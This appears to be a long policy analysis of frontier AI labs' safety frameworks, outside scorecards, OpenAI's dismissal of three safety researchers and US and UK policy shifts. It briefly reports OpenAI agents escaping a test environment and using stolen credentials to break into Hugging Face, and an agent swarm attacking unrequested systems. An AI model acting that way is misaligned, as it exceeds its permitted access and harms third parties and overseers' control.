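OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, scored models as low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. OpenAI would release a model only if it scored medium or lower with safeguards in place, and would pause development if it still scored critical. In April 2025 OpenAI reduced the levels to high and critical and stopped tracking persuasion. A model at the high level needed adequate safeguards before release. At the critical level, OpenAI would halt development until it had specified what safeguards would be adequate.

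The 2025 text also said that OpenAI might relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment, check that the adjustment did not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and stay more protective than the other developer. This is stricter than Anthropic's version 3.0 in one respect, because OpenAI still starts from the full safeguards and must announce any departure from them.

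In the February 2025 revision of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind described some of its safeguards as recommendations to the whole industry, which it might not adopt unless others did. Anthropic separated its own plans from its advice to the industry a year later. Google DeepMind revised its framework again in September 2025, adding a threshold for models that could manipulate people on a large scale.

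Meta's Frontier AI Framework, from February 2025, is blunter. Meta would stop developing a model at the critical level and would not release one at the high level. But a model counts as critical only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack, so Meta's model would no longer qualify once a rival's model could do the same thing. The threshold therefore already includes an exception for when competitors are careless. xAI's framework of August 2025 had the advantage of numerical limits that outsiders could test. The company would release a model only if it answered fewer than one in twenty requests on restricted subjects and lied less than half the time on a test of honesty under pressure, which is a lenient standard for honesty.

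### The argument against pausing alone

Anthropic mainly justifies version 3.0 with the familiar argument that if a careful company stops, careless ones will set the pace. It adds that the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research and influence the others, so pausing alone could make the world less safe.

The argument is easier to judge with numbers, which are invented here. Two companies, Careful and Rival, are both close to building a dangerous model. Careful wants only to keep down the chance of a catastrophe, and estimates it like this:

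| | Rival races | Rival pauses |
|---|---|---|
| Careful races | 20% | 12% |
| Careful pauses | 25% | 2% |

Careful should race if Rival races, since 20% is better than 25%, and pause if Rival pauses. So a company that cares only about safety will still refuse to promise an unconditional pause, and will instead offer to pause if the other company does. Anthropic did roughly this, and on these numbers it was right.

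The argument depends on the 25%, though. If Careful stops alone, the world no longer faces the danger from Careful's own models, and Rival feels less pressure to hurry, which together lower the risk by d points. The world also loses Careful's safety research and good example, which raises the risk by s points. The risk after a lone pause is therefore 20 − d + s, so racing is safer only if s is larger than d. If d is 4 and s is 9, the risk is 25% and Careful should keep going. If d is 4 and s is only 2, the risk is 18% and Careful should stop. Anthropic asserts, in effect, that s is larger. It may be, but Anthropic has given no estimate of either quantity, and a company is a poor judge of how much the world would miss it. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field", which is part of d.

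Williams and Freund think a pause would also have been a credible sign that Anthropic took the risks seriously, and could have prompted others to act. Suppose Rival follows with probability q, perhaps because a government makes it. The expected risk from pausing is then 2q + 25(1 − q). On the same numbers that justified racing, this falls below 20, making a pause the better choice, once q is above 5/23, or about 22%. Anthropic evidently thought the chance was lower, given the politics of early 2026.

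But Rival also believes that it is the careful one, so it draws the same table with the names swapped and concludes that it must race. They can't both be right about who is careful, but neither has any reason to back down, so they end up at 20% when both would have preferred 2%. Any company can use this argument to justify going ahead, so outsiders can't use it to decide which company to believe.

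Profit makes an agreement to pause harder to keep. When both companies have paused, a company that cares only about safety has no reason to restart, because restarting would raise the risk from 2% to 12%. But a company that also cares about profit will restart if being alone in the market is worth more to it than avoiding those 10 percentage points of risk. A conditional promise then isn't enough, and somebody has to inspect the companies and punish cheating.

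Anthropic admits that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen". It gave up its promise in anticipation of a situation where keeping it would require a sacrifice, which is the only kind where such a promise makes a difference. The best defense of this decision is that withdrawing a promise early is more honest than breaking it under pressure.

### Anthropic's complaint about governments

Anthropic also blamed politics. It had hoped that when a model approached one of its thresholds, it could show governments the evidence and they would require safeguards of all AI companies. By 2026, it wrote, governments had been slow to act, and policy had shifted toward competitiveness and economic growth. Some of the safeguards it had planned for later levels were also beyond what any single company could achieve. It cited a RAND report on protecting model weights, which concluded that stopping the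 most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

This is a reasonable explanation for part of the change. A company can't be expected to defeat foreign intelligence services on its own, and a government that wanted it to could have offered help. But the 2023 promise didn't depend on government action. Anthropic also says its tests turned out to be inconclusive, a problem that had nothing to do with politics. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer show that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high either. Slower laboratory trials were ambiguous too, and better models were out before the trials finished. It is hard to blame officials for not acting on a warning when the company couldn't say whether its own tests had found a danger.

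Governments had also acted. Anthropic itself points out that California, New York and the EU had begun to require companies to publish safety frameworks, partly modeled on its own.

Williams and Freund argue that if only regulation can solve the problem, Anthropic should push for it harder than it has, though they acknowledge that the politics are difficult. The company's one big attempt went badly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, judged that its leaked draft bill would have overridden so much state law that it was not clearly better than no bill. In his November essay, Amodei instead wrote that a federal law should mainly set a minimum and leave states free to go further.

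### Critics and defenders

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0 at Anthropic, expected people to be upset. In *responsible scaling policy v3*, posted on the day of the release, he describes the old impression of the policy as "binding ourselves to the mast" and says the company had always reserved the right to revise its commitments if rivals didn't make similar ones. The text did reserve that right, but this doesn't explain why Anthropic let people believe otherwise for so long. Williams and Freund, who are sympathetic to the new version, say the company gave the impression of a binding commitment and failed to correct it.

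Williams and Freund disliked the policy at first but changed their minds while studying it. Their main objection was that the old promise had discouraged Anthropic from releasing a dangerous model. Breaking it would have brought public scrutiny and perhaps regulators, whereas a Risk Report admitting to high risk would attract much less attention. They then compared the alternatives. Anthropic could have paused and fallen behind, or kept the promise and used its exception, which would have given it a reason to understate the danger. Openly dropping the promise and reporting more seemed better to them than either. They still worry that Anthropic sets its own goals and judges whether it has met them, and that other companies will weaken their promises without publishing similar reports. They also think Anthropic could easily have promised a minimum amount of staff or money for safety, which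 is probably their most practical suggestion.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, objects to the strategy behind the policy. Amodei calls it a "race to the top", in which a leading company makes good practices attractive and others copy them to win recruits and customers. Mowshowitz (2026) replies in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the company is racing to superintelligence in order to run this other race, and so draws its rivals into both. He thinks the safety practices at the top are "still woefully inadequate". He also notes that a company can set a good example from second place, and Amodei agrees that this works to some extent. In terms of the worked example, he thinks d is large and s doesn't require being in front.

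His verdict on Anthropic is mixed. He credits it with bold stands that required real sacrifice, but thinks it can be the best available company and still not be good enough. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk and grades the labs, is harsher. Techkoll reports that in November the institute and its president, Max Tegmark, condemned Anthropic for racing recklessly toward self-improving AI.

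Whether the defenders or the critics are right depends mostly on how strong the old promise was. If it already had almost no force after October 2024, Anthropic gave up very little in 2026 and gained some useful reporting. The critics can answer that the public didn't know this, and that a promise people believe in restrains a company even if its lawyers know how weak it is.

### Proposals for agreed limits

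By the autumn of 2026, the labs were asking for what Anthropic had said was missing, a slowdown that applied to all of them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) called for companies to improve their models more slowly. He cited the speed of progress and an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked it to attack. Gibson (2026) reports in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* that the heads of some of the largest AI companies joined the call within two days.

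Amodei's plan has three steps. First, companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, so that the evaluators can check what the companies do. Second, companies in democratic countries agree on common standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, democracies try to reach an understanding with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed on its own only to the first step, and said in November that it had begun working with the evaluators. That step is the right place to start, because a company that can't see whether its rival is pausing has no reason to pause. Limits agreed among competitors also raise legal problems, and Amodei wrote that some forms would need government support.

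He specified that pacing does not mean halting training. He also wrote that a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling them. That same year, his company promised to pause if its safeguards fell behind. The two positions are compatible, since the promise concerned future models, but they show that he hardly expected to have to act on it soon.

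OpenAI's proposals came in November. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, called for limits across the industry, with perplexity as a shared measure, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development* (2026) adds that the limits would rest only partly on that number. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If p₁ to p_N are the probabilities that the model gave to each of the N pieces of text that actually came next, then

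perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N).

A model that always gives the right continuation a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2, and one that always gives it a probability of one tenth has a perplexity of 10, so lower is better. Perplexity is appealing because any lab can calculate it for any model and get a single number.

On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, set out the general proposal in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that labs would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and would have to show that their safeguards worked before passing each one. The limits could loosen as safety techniques improved and people became more capable. Altman and Brockman argue that even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond human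 control if it were far beyond human understanding. This goes further than the older frameworks, which let a company release a model of any ability once it had adequate safeguards. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes their statement that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future.

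That is a striking sentence from the head of a company trying to build superintelligence, but it does not yet require OpenAI to give anything up. The proposal describes what all labs should accept, and in the same post Altman and Brockman say it is imperative to keep building smarter AI.

Perplexity would be a weak basis for such limits on its own. Labs also improve their models through reinforcement learning, which rewards them for completing tasks. This can make a model much better at hacking or research without making it any better at predicting ordinary text, so a lab could stay within the limit while its models grew more dangerous.

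On the same day as Altman and Brockman's proposal, Amodei published a second essay with principles for legislation, including a speed limit on AI that improves itself. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safeguards could keep up. In the essay, Amodei still called pausing development "both infeasible and undesirable", but said that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. The pause in releases came nine months after Anthropic dropped its promise to make one, and no clause about competitors in its policy required it.

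## How outside reviewers graded companies' conduct

The frontier labs wrote their own safety frameworks and mostly judge their own compliance. Outsiders have also assessed their conduct several times since 2023. Anthropic and OpenAI take the top two places in the three most detailed scorecards, but their scores depend heavily on how strict the graders were.

### The AI Safety Index of July 2026

The best-known scorecard is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), now in its fourth edition. The institute graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. Its staff collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 from public documents, news reports, benchmark results and a survey of the companies.

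Seven outside experts graded the companies, including Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard textbook on AI, and David Krueger, who initiated the 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI and was a founding research director at UK AISI. Each reviewer graded only the domains closest to their own field and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute converted the letter grades to numbers, averaged the reviewers' grades within each domain, and then averaged the six domain scores.

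On the institute's scale, an A+ is worth 4.3, an A 4.0, an A- 3.7, and so on down to 0.7 for a D- and 0 for an F. The overall letter grades match the scores only if the institute rounds down. Anthropic's 2.66, for example, is a C+ because it is just below the 2.7 needed for a B-.

| Company | Overall, December 2025 | Overall, July 2026 | Score, July 2026 | Existential safety, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
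| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | D+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | D |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | F |
| Z.ai | D | D- | 0.88 | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 | F |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | 0.33 | F |

Of the eight companies graded in both editions, four received lower grades, one received a higher grade and three stayed the same. Two of these changes mean little, since OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02 and Meta earned its D+ by the same margin. The institute had also changed its grading method, adding a reviewer and two indicators, one on serious incidents and one on military work. xAI's fall from fourth place to seventh is harder to dismiss. Reviewers cited reports that people had used its chatbot, Grok, to produce sexual images of children on a large scale.

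Chinese companies had the lowest grades in December, according to The Independent. By July, Z.ai and Alibaba had passed xAI. Mistral, a French company new to the index, was last.

The Future of Life Institute's text doesn't always match its table. The results chapter gives OpenAI a C+ where the table has a C, and 2.28 is a C if the institute rounds down. According to the summary, no company scored above a C- on existential safety, which would lead most readers to think that at least one company earned a C-. The highest grade in the table for that domain is a D+, and the chapter on the domain repeats it, so the D+ is almost certainly right. The institute's website also describes a grading scale without pluses or minuses, which could not produce most of these grades.

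### Grades for existential safety

The heads of the three leading companies signed the extinction statement in 2023, yet the best grade any of them received for preparing for that danger is a D+. The institute assessed each company's published strategy, monitoring of models during internal use, safety research, and support for outside researchers. The three leaders did better than the others because of their research, but reviewers found "no explicit safety strategy" even at these companies. One reviewer called Anthropic's plan "sensible but entirely inadequate". The results were no better in December, when Fortune (2025) reported only Ds and Fs.

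A reviewer also objected to the labs' reliance on interpretability, the attempt to understand a model's internal workings, because "detection is not prevention". A company that sees its model planning to escape still has to be able to stop it. But the company is unlikely to stop a plan it can't see, so this is an argument against relying on interpretability alone.

Existential safety counts for only a sixth of the overall grade. Without it, Anthropic's average would be about 2.9. The D+ for existential safety is therefore a much better measure than the overall C+ of whether the labs act on their own extinction warnings. The overall grade is more useful to people such as Heidy Khlaaf, who think discussions of AI safety neglect present harm, because nine of the 37 indicators cover current harms. Reviewers also criticized OpenAI and Google DeepMind over lawsuits that blame chatbots for users'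 suicides.

The reviewers' most concrete complaints were about testing. No company had run a human uplift trial, a controlled experiment on how much a model helps people do harm, on its flagship model. OpenAI disclosed that outside testing of its model "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". Testing a model before release protects the public, but it doesn't address the risk of staff already using a dangerous model.

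### Promises to the White House

Graders can also hold companies to promises they made to governments. In July 2023 the Biden White House obtained voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple in July 2024. The companies made eight promises. They would:

- test their models with internal and external teams
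- share information about risks
- protect unreleased model weights
- reward outsiders who report flaws
- help people recognize AI-generated sound and images
- publish their models' abilities and limits
- study risks to society
- put AI to work on problems such as climate change and cancer

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, broke these eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored 16 companies on each, based on what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored everything separately and agreed about three quarters of the time, and the whole team settled the rest. OpenAI met 25 of the 30 indicators, or 83.3%. Anthropic scored 80%, Google 76.7% and Apple 13.3%, and the average was a little over half.

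The companies did worst on protecting model weights, or at least on showing that they protected them. Eleven of the sixteen scored zero, three met two of the three indicators, and two met one. That makes 8 out of a possible 48, or 17%. Wang and colleagues give this average in one place but 22.9% in another, which doesn't fit their company scores. A zero doesn't prove that a company's security was poor, because companies have good reasons not to describe their defenses in public.

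Other scores were too generous. Fourteen companies got full marks for helping people recognize AI-generated sound and images, many because they made no models that produced either. Meta earned its point for protecting children by partnering with Thorn, a group that fights child abuse, although Wang and colleagues note that encryption on Meta's platforms prevents the company from detecting child sexual exploitation. Wang and colleagues deliberately gave credit for any constructive step, even when the company also undercut it. OpenAI could therefore score 83.3% despite doing many things that the public would regard as breaking the promises.

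The White House also did badly. It said it would keep reminding the companies of their responsibilities but set up no way to monitor them, so the promises demanded little of the companies that made them or the government that announced them. The public had to rely on academics to find out two years later how well the companies had kept their promises.

### Promises at Seoul

On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which went further than the earlier promises. AGORA, an archive of AI policy, has a copy of the text, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company promised to publish a safety framework, set thresholds above which a risk would be intolerable, and explain how it would stay below them. If it could not stay below them, it promised "not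 to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

Two governments had obtained a pause commitment from 16 companies, most of which had never published one. This is some of the better evidence that governments took the danger seriously at the time, although the companies set their own thresholds and faced no penalty. The companies could also change their approach later if they publicly explained why. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all since weakened their own pledges to pause. It is unclear whether they broke the Seoul promise, because the text doesn't specify whether a company that may revise its approach may also abandon the main element.

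Publishing a framework was the easiest part of the promise to check. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (ITU, 2025), from the United Nations' telecommunications agency, gives the deadline as 10 February 2025. Nine days later The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, announced that most signatories, including Mistral, Meta and xAI, had failed to meet every part of the promise.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) later reviewed companies' frameworks for SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies risk management, in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They found that ten of the original 16 companies had published frameworks. Inflection, Mistral, the United Arab Emirates' Technology Innovation Institute and China's Zhipu had not, and IBM and Samsung appear in neither list. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute found that Mistral and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, still had none.

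Stelling and colleagues also graded the contents of 12 frameworks, two of them from companies that joined after Seoul, on 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A firm commitment scored higher than a phrase like "may consider". Anthropic scored 34%, OpenAI 33% and Cohere, in last place, 8%. The median was 18%. The researchers graded only AI companies, so nobody can tell whether a real airline would have scored much higher on the same test. A better benchmark is the 54% that a company would score if it copied the best existing practice on every criterion, which is 20 points above Anthropic's score.

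xAI is the clearest example of a company whose published framework restrained it very little. Its draft contained thresholds for dangerous capabilities. In July 2025 it released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks, and it did so without a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model and its test results, although it had committed to sharing such results. The final framework came out in August, about six months late, without those thresholds. Stelling and colleagues give xAI 16%, the same as Nvidia, because they grade what a framework contains and not what the company does.

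Rankings also depend on what evidence graders count. Stelling and colleagues put Meta slightly ahead of Google DeepMind because Meta's framework has firmer wording and more detailed threat scenarios. The Future of Life Institute, which also counts research and model cards, puts Google DeepMind well ahead. Even the same questions can produce very different results. The institute used SaferAI's indicators to grade safety frameworks, and its reviewers gave Anthropic a B-. Anthropic's 34% on those indicators was for an earlier version of its framework that still contained a promise to pause. Anthropic had dropped that promise by the time it received the B-, and the grade was higher because the institute's reviewers used a more lenient standard.

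### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Graders who rely on published documents need people inside the companies to tell them what the documents leave out, so how a company treats those people is part of its safety record.

In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that some of its AI agents had escaped their test environment and used stolen login details to hack into Hugging Face, a hub where developers share AI models. OpenAI let two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, examine its internal records, and METR published a detailed report in late August. In September Sam Altman promised outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees.

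On 1 October the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR in the investigation, and Balesni had also worked on it. A week later the three published a letter to OpenAI's safety committees, Korbak, Wang and Balesni's *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, in which they gave their side:

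- **Korbak** tried to follow policies that OpenAI was still writing while the investigation went on. He says that OpenAI told him, without putting it in writing, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote.
- **Balesni** was working with other companies on keeping models' written reasoning readable, so that people can monitor what the models are doing. He says he removed sensitive details before sharing anything, and that senior people at OpenAI supported the work.
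- **Wang** had access to an executive's email for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it. She opened a sensitive message by accident and says she reported it within minutes.

All three deny being the source of a leak to the press about the design of OpenAI's latest models.

OpenAI says it dismissed the three safety researchers for a "breach of trust" and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI accused all three of violating its policies more than once, and not only in their work with outside evaluators. A research leader wrote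 in an internal memo, which OpenAI gave to NPR, that the company "strongly" agreed with the letter's recommendations. METR declined to comment.

The two sides agree on more than their tone suggests. Wang admits that she opened the email, and Korbak agrees that OpenAI objected to his dealings with METR. They disagree about whether the three broke rules that existed at the time, and whether OpenAI would have dismissed less outspoken people for the same conduct. By 9 October neither side had published evidence that would settle either question. OpenAI could settle the first by saying which rules the three broke. It may have legal or privacy reasons not to, but its remaining employees then have to guess what they may tell an outside evaluator, which discourages them from talking even if OpenAI's motives were proper.

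The index's reviewers already had doubts about OpenAI's treatment of dissent before the October dismissals, which came four months too late to affect its grade. Of the nine companies, only OpenAI and Anthropic have published a whistleblower policy, which helped OpenAI get a C for governance. But the reviewers thought OpenAI's record did not match its policy, and cited the alleged firing of another employee, Ryan Beiermeister. They were harsher about Meta, which had enforced an agreement that stopped someone from criticizing the company.

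### The limits of grading

All three scorecards depend mostly on what companies choose to publish. A careful but secretive company can therefore score worse than a careless one that publishes a lot. The institute acknowledges that it cannot verify what companies tell it and has to assume their official reports are truthful.

The survey adds to this problem. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI didn't answer it, and they are also the four lowest companies in the table. Careless companies are probably less likely to answer, and companies that don't answer probably lose marks because reviewers have less evidence to credit. Answering the survey is also one of the 37 indicators.

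The Future of Life Institute also campaigns on AI risk, and it states openly that the index is meant to put reputational pressure on companies. One indicator is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe, which is as much a political position as a safety practice. Axios points out that several reviewers share the institute's fears. Mistral complains that the method penalizes companies like itself that release their model weights and leave customers to add the safety controls they need.

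These biases matter more for the grades than for the ranking. Reviewers who fear extinction will probably give every company lower grades, but that doesn't explain why they put Anthropic above xAI. Wang and colleagues, who worked from promises the White House had chosen, also put OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the top three. The ranking of the leading American labs is therefore fairly solid, but it is much less clear how bad a C+ is.

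These grades don't show whether the labs have been more careful than governments. The institute's reviewers grade companies against an absolute standard, and a D+ could be compared with a government's record only if someone had graded governments on the same questions. The related projects that the institute lists also assess companies, and none scores governments on frontier AI safety. They are a ranking of safety frameworks, two trackers of the labs' safety work, an index of transparency and a study of company disclosures to the G7.

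Governments do affect the companies' grades, however. The institute's reviewers read a summary of Chinese rules before they graded, and the institute writes that the grades of Z.ai and Alibaba largely reflect regulation in China rather than the companies' own initiative. It also says that five companies published or updated fuller frameworks as legal deadlines in the United States and the EU approached. Lawmakers therefore deserve some of the credit for the labs' safety documents. But regulation does not guarantee a good grade. The institute calls the EU a leader in AI safety regulation, yet Mistral, the EU's top AI company, came last.

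## The 2025 turn toward AI dominance and the renamed safety institutes

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued on 30 October 2023, contained the US government's strongest demand on the frontier labs. President Trump revoked it less than fifteen months later, on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office. Within five months, the new administration had made AI dominance its official policy, refused to sign an international statement in Paris, and removed the word "safety" from the name of its testing body. Britain also refused to sign the statement, and renamed its own institute three days later. Critics saw both governments as giving up on AI safety. Their case is strong for the American rules but weak for the British institute.

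### What Executive Order 14110 required

The presidential order applied to "dual-use foundation models", which were general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters that could seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. The definition in the Federal Register's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) gives three examples: a model might help non-experts make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, automate powerful cyberattacks, or evade human control "through means of deception or obfuscation". The third example is close to what the lab heads had warned about five months earlier.

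The Secretary of Commerce had 90 days to start requiring companies to report three things:

- what training they were doing or planning, and how they protected it
- who held the model's weights, and how they secured them
- how the model did in red-team tests, in which people deliberately try to make it misbehave, and what the company had done about the results

Until the government wrote its own testing guidelines, the reported test results had to cover biological weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws, and whether the model could copy or spread itself.

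The duty covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if trained mainly on biological sequences. Companies also had to report any computing cluster capable of 10²⁰ operations per second. At full capacity, a cluster of that size would reach the general threshold in 10⁶ seconds, or about twelve days, and the biological one in 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes. Officials would therefore have known about the machines before anyone had trained the model. The order also directed Commerce to propose rules making American cloud companies report foreigners who used their computers to train large models.

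The order only required companies to report. A company could have told the government that its model helped novices make a pathogen and then released it, because the reporting section gave officials no power to stop the release. Anthropic's own policy was stricter on paper, since it promised a pause. But Anthropic could rewrite that promise at any time, while a company couldn't exempt itself from the order. A president could cancel the order overnight, however, and one did so thirteen months before Anthropic dropped its promise.

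### Dominance as policy

Trump revoked Biden's AI order along with others in Executive Order 14148, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Three days later he signed its replacement, Executive Order 14179, which makes it US policy "to sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" to promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. In the Federal Register (2025) text of the new order, the word "safe" appears only in the title of Biden's order.

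The new order had a narrower effect than its wording suggests. Trump's advisers had to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order, but agencies had to suspend, revise or rescind only the actions that conflicted with the goal of AI dominance. The reporting requirement lost its legal basis, but the government's testing institute remained.

Vice President JD Vance explained the policy to other governments at a summit in Paris on 11 February, telling them he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety. He also said that nobody would win the AI future "by hand-wringing about safety" (The Spectator, *JD Vance's full speech on AI and the EU*). The R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* welcomed the speech as a rejection of European-style precaution.

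Vance said that heavy regulation would unfairly benefit the companies already in the lead and would paralyze a promising technology. The first concern is reasonable for rules that labs help to write, and Altman had openly hoped in 2015 for rules that would slow some developers and speed up others. But it is a poor argument against the reporting rule that Trump had just revoked. That rule covered only companies rich enough to pay for 10²⁶ computing operations and a few makers of biological models, so its burden fell mainly on the leaders.

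### The Paris statement

About 60 countries, including China, France and India, signed the summit's closing statement. It promised an open, inclusive and ethical approach to AI and listed safety among its aims, along with closing digital divides and making AI sustainable. The United States and Britain didn't sign.

The US government gave no reasons for not signing the AI Action Summit declaration, according to the Law Gazette. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* reports that the US disliked the emphasis on multilateralism, inclusivity and diversity. A British government spokesperson told the BBC that the government agreed with much of the declaration but thought it lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address the "harder questions" about national security. Taken at face value, this means that Britain refused to sign because the declaration was too weak.

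Some doubted the British government's explanation for not signing the declaration. The BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* reports that Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, found it hard to pinpoint anything in the text that the government could disagree with. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking organization Full Fact thought Britain was undercutting its credibility as a leader on safe AI. UKAI, a trade body, cautiously welcomed the refusal, partly because it kept open the chance to work closely with American partners. Downing Street denied that it was following the United States. That denial and UKAI's approval can both be sincere, but it would be surprising if relations with Washington had played no part.

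Either way, the refusals are weak evidence of the two governments' views on safety. The statement set out ambitions and imposed no duties, so signing it would have required almost nothing of them, and they lost some goodwill by refusing. Vance's speech is better evidence of the American position, because he chose the words himself.

### Testing and interpretability in the AI Action Plan

The White House published its AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025. The introduction, which the Washington think tank CNAS reproduced with comments in *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), begins with a race for "global dominance" and promises to remove regulations that slow companies down. Vivek Chilukuri, a CNAS researcher, pointed out that a government can't easily announce that it wants dominance and also persuade its allies to depend on its technology.

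The plan also has passages that a safety researcher could have written. "Today, the inner workings of frontier AI systems are poorly understood," the White House wrote, adding that developers often can't explain why a model produced a particular answer. It recommended a program on three problems, led by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, with help from CAISI, the renamed US institute:

- interpretability
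- control, meaning ways of keeping an AI system within limits even if it misbehaves
- robustness against inputs designed to fool a model

AGORA's full text of the *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) gives a military reason for wanting to understand AI, which is that nobody can safely use an unpredictable system in defense "or other applications where lives are at stake". That is a good reason, but the military motive matters less than it might seem, because a tool that shows a general why a model chose a target would also show a safety researcher why it lied.

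On testing, the White House recommended guidelines for agencies that evaluate AI systems, places to try out new systems in realistic conditions, and meetings at least twice a year for agencies and researchers to compare methods. It wanted the government to monitor "emerging and unforeseen risks", but it didn't propose requiring developers to test anything or report their findings to the government. It also told the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that houses CAISI, to delete references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guide to managing AI risk, and it assigned CAISI to check Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points.

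Specialists liked the research program. Joe O'Brien of IAPS, an AI policy institute, called it "great to see" and hoped it would extend to topics that companies neglect, such as how AI agents behave with one another. LawAI, a legal research group, thought each of the interpretability recommendations would probably help the security of frontier AI. AEI's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), however, listed interpretability among the White House plan's high-stakes gaps. That is odd because the plan has a section on the subject, but the criticism is fair if AEI meant that the section only makes recommendations. The section names the agencies that should do the research and specifies no funding.

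### The two institutes before and after

Britain and the United States renamed their AI safety institutes within four months of each other. Peter Kyle, Britain's technology secretary, announced the new name, the AI Security Institute, on 14 February 2025. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, announced that the US institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation on 3 June.

| | UK AISI | CAISI |
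|---|---|---|
| Mission after renaming | Study the most serious risks, as evidence for policymakers; protect national security and citizens from crime | Be industry's main contact in government for testing; support innovation; protect national security |
| Risks it gained or stressed | Fraud and child sexual abuse images; models from any country, open or closed | Backdoors and foreign influence in rivals' AI systems |
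| Risks it lost or left unnamed | Bias and freedom of speech | Models that evade human control, which Biden's order had named |
| Agreements with companies | Voluntary before and after | Voluntary before and after |
| Budget and staff | No figures in the announcement | No figures in the announcement |

The gap in the last row is unfortunate, because funding is hard evidence to fake. Britain's institute grew out of a taskforce that started with £100 million, but neither minister said whether the renamed body would have more or less money than before. The available evidence on staffing is indirect. In November 2024, the US institute created a taskforce on national security testing with members from the defense, energy, homeland security and health departments. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* records that by May 2026, under CAISI, the taskforce had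 participants from more than ten agencies. It would probably not have grown if the government had meant to starve the institute of resources, though other agencies' staff are no substitute for the institute's own.

### Kyle's two accounts

Kyle gave the institute a new team on criminal misuse, shared with the Home Office, and ruled out work on bias. His claim in the same announcement that the institute's work "won't change" therefore wasn't quite true. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, said that it had focused on security from the start. In a letter to a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025) explained that other programs in his department were handling bias.

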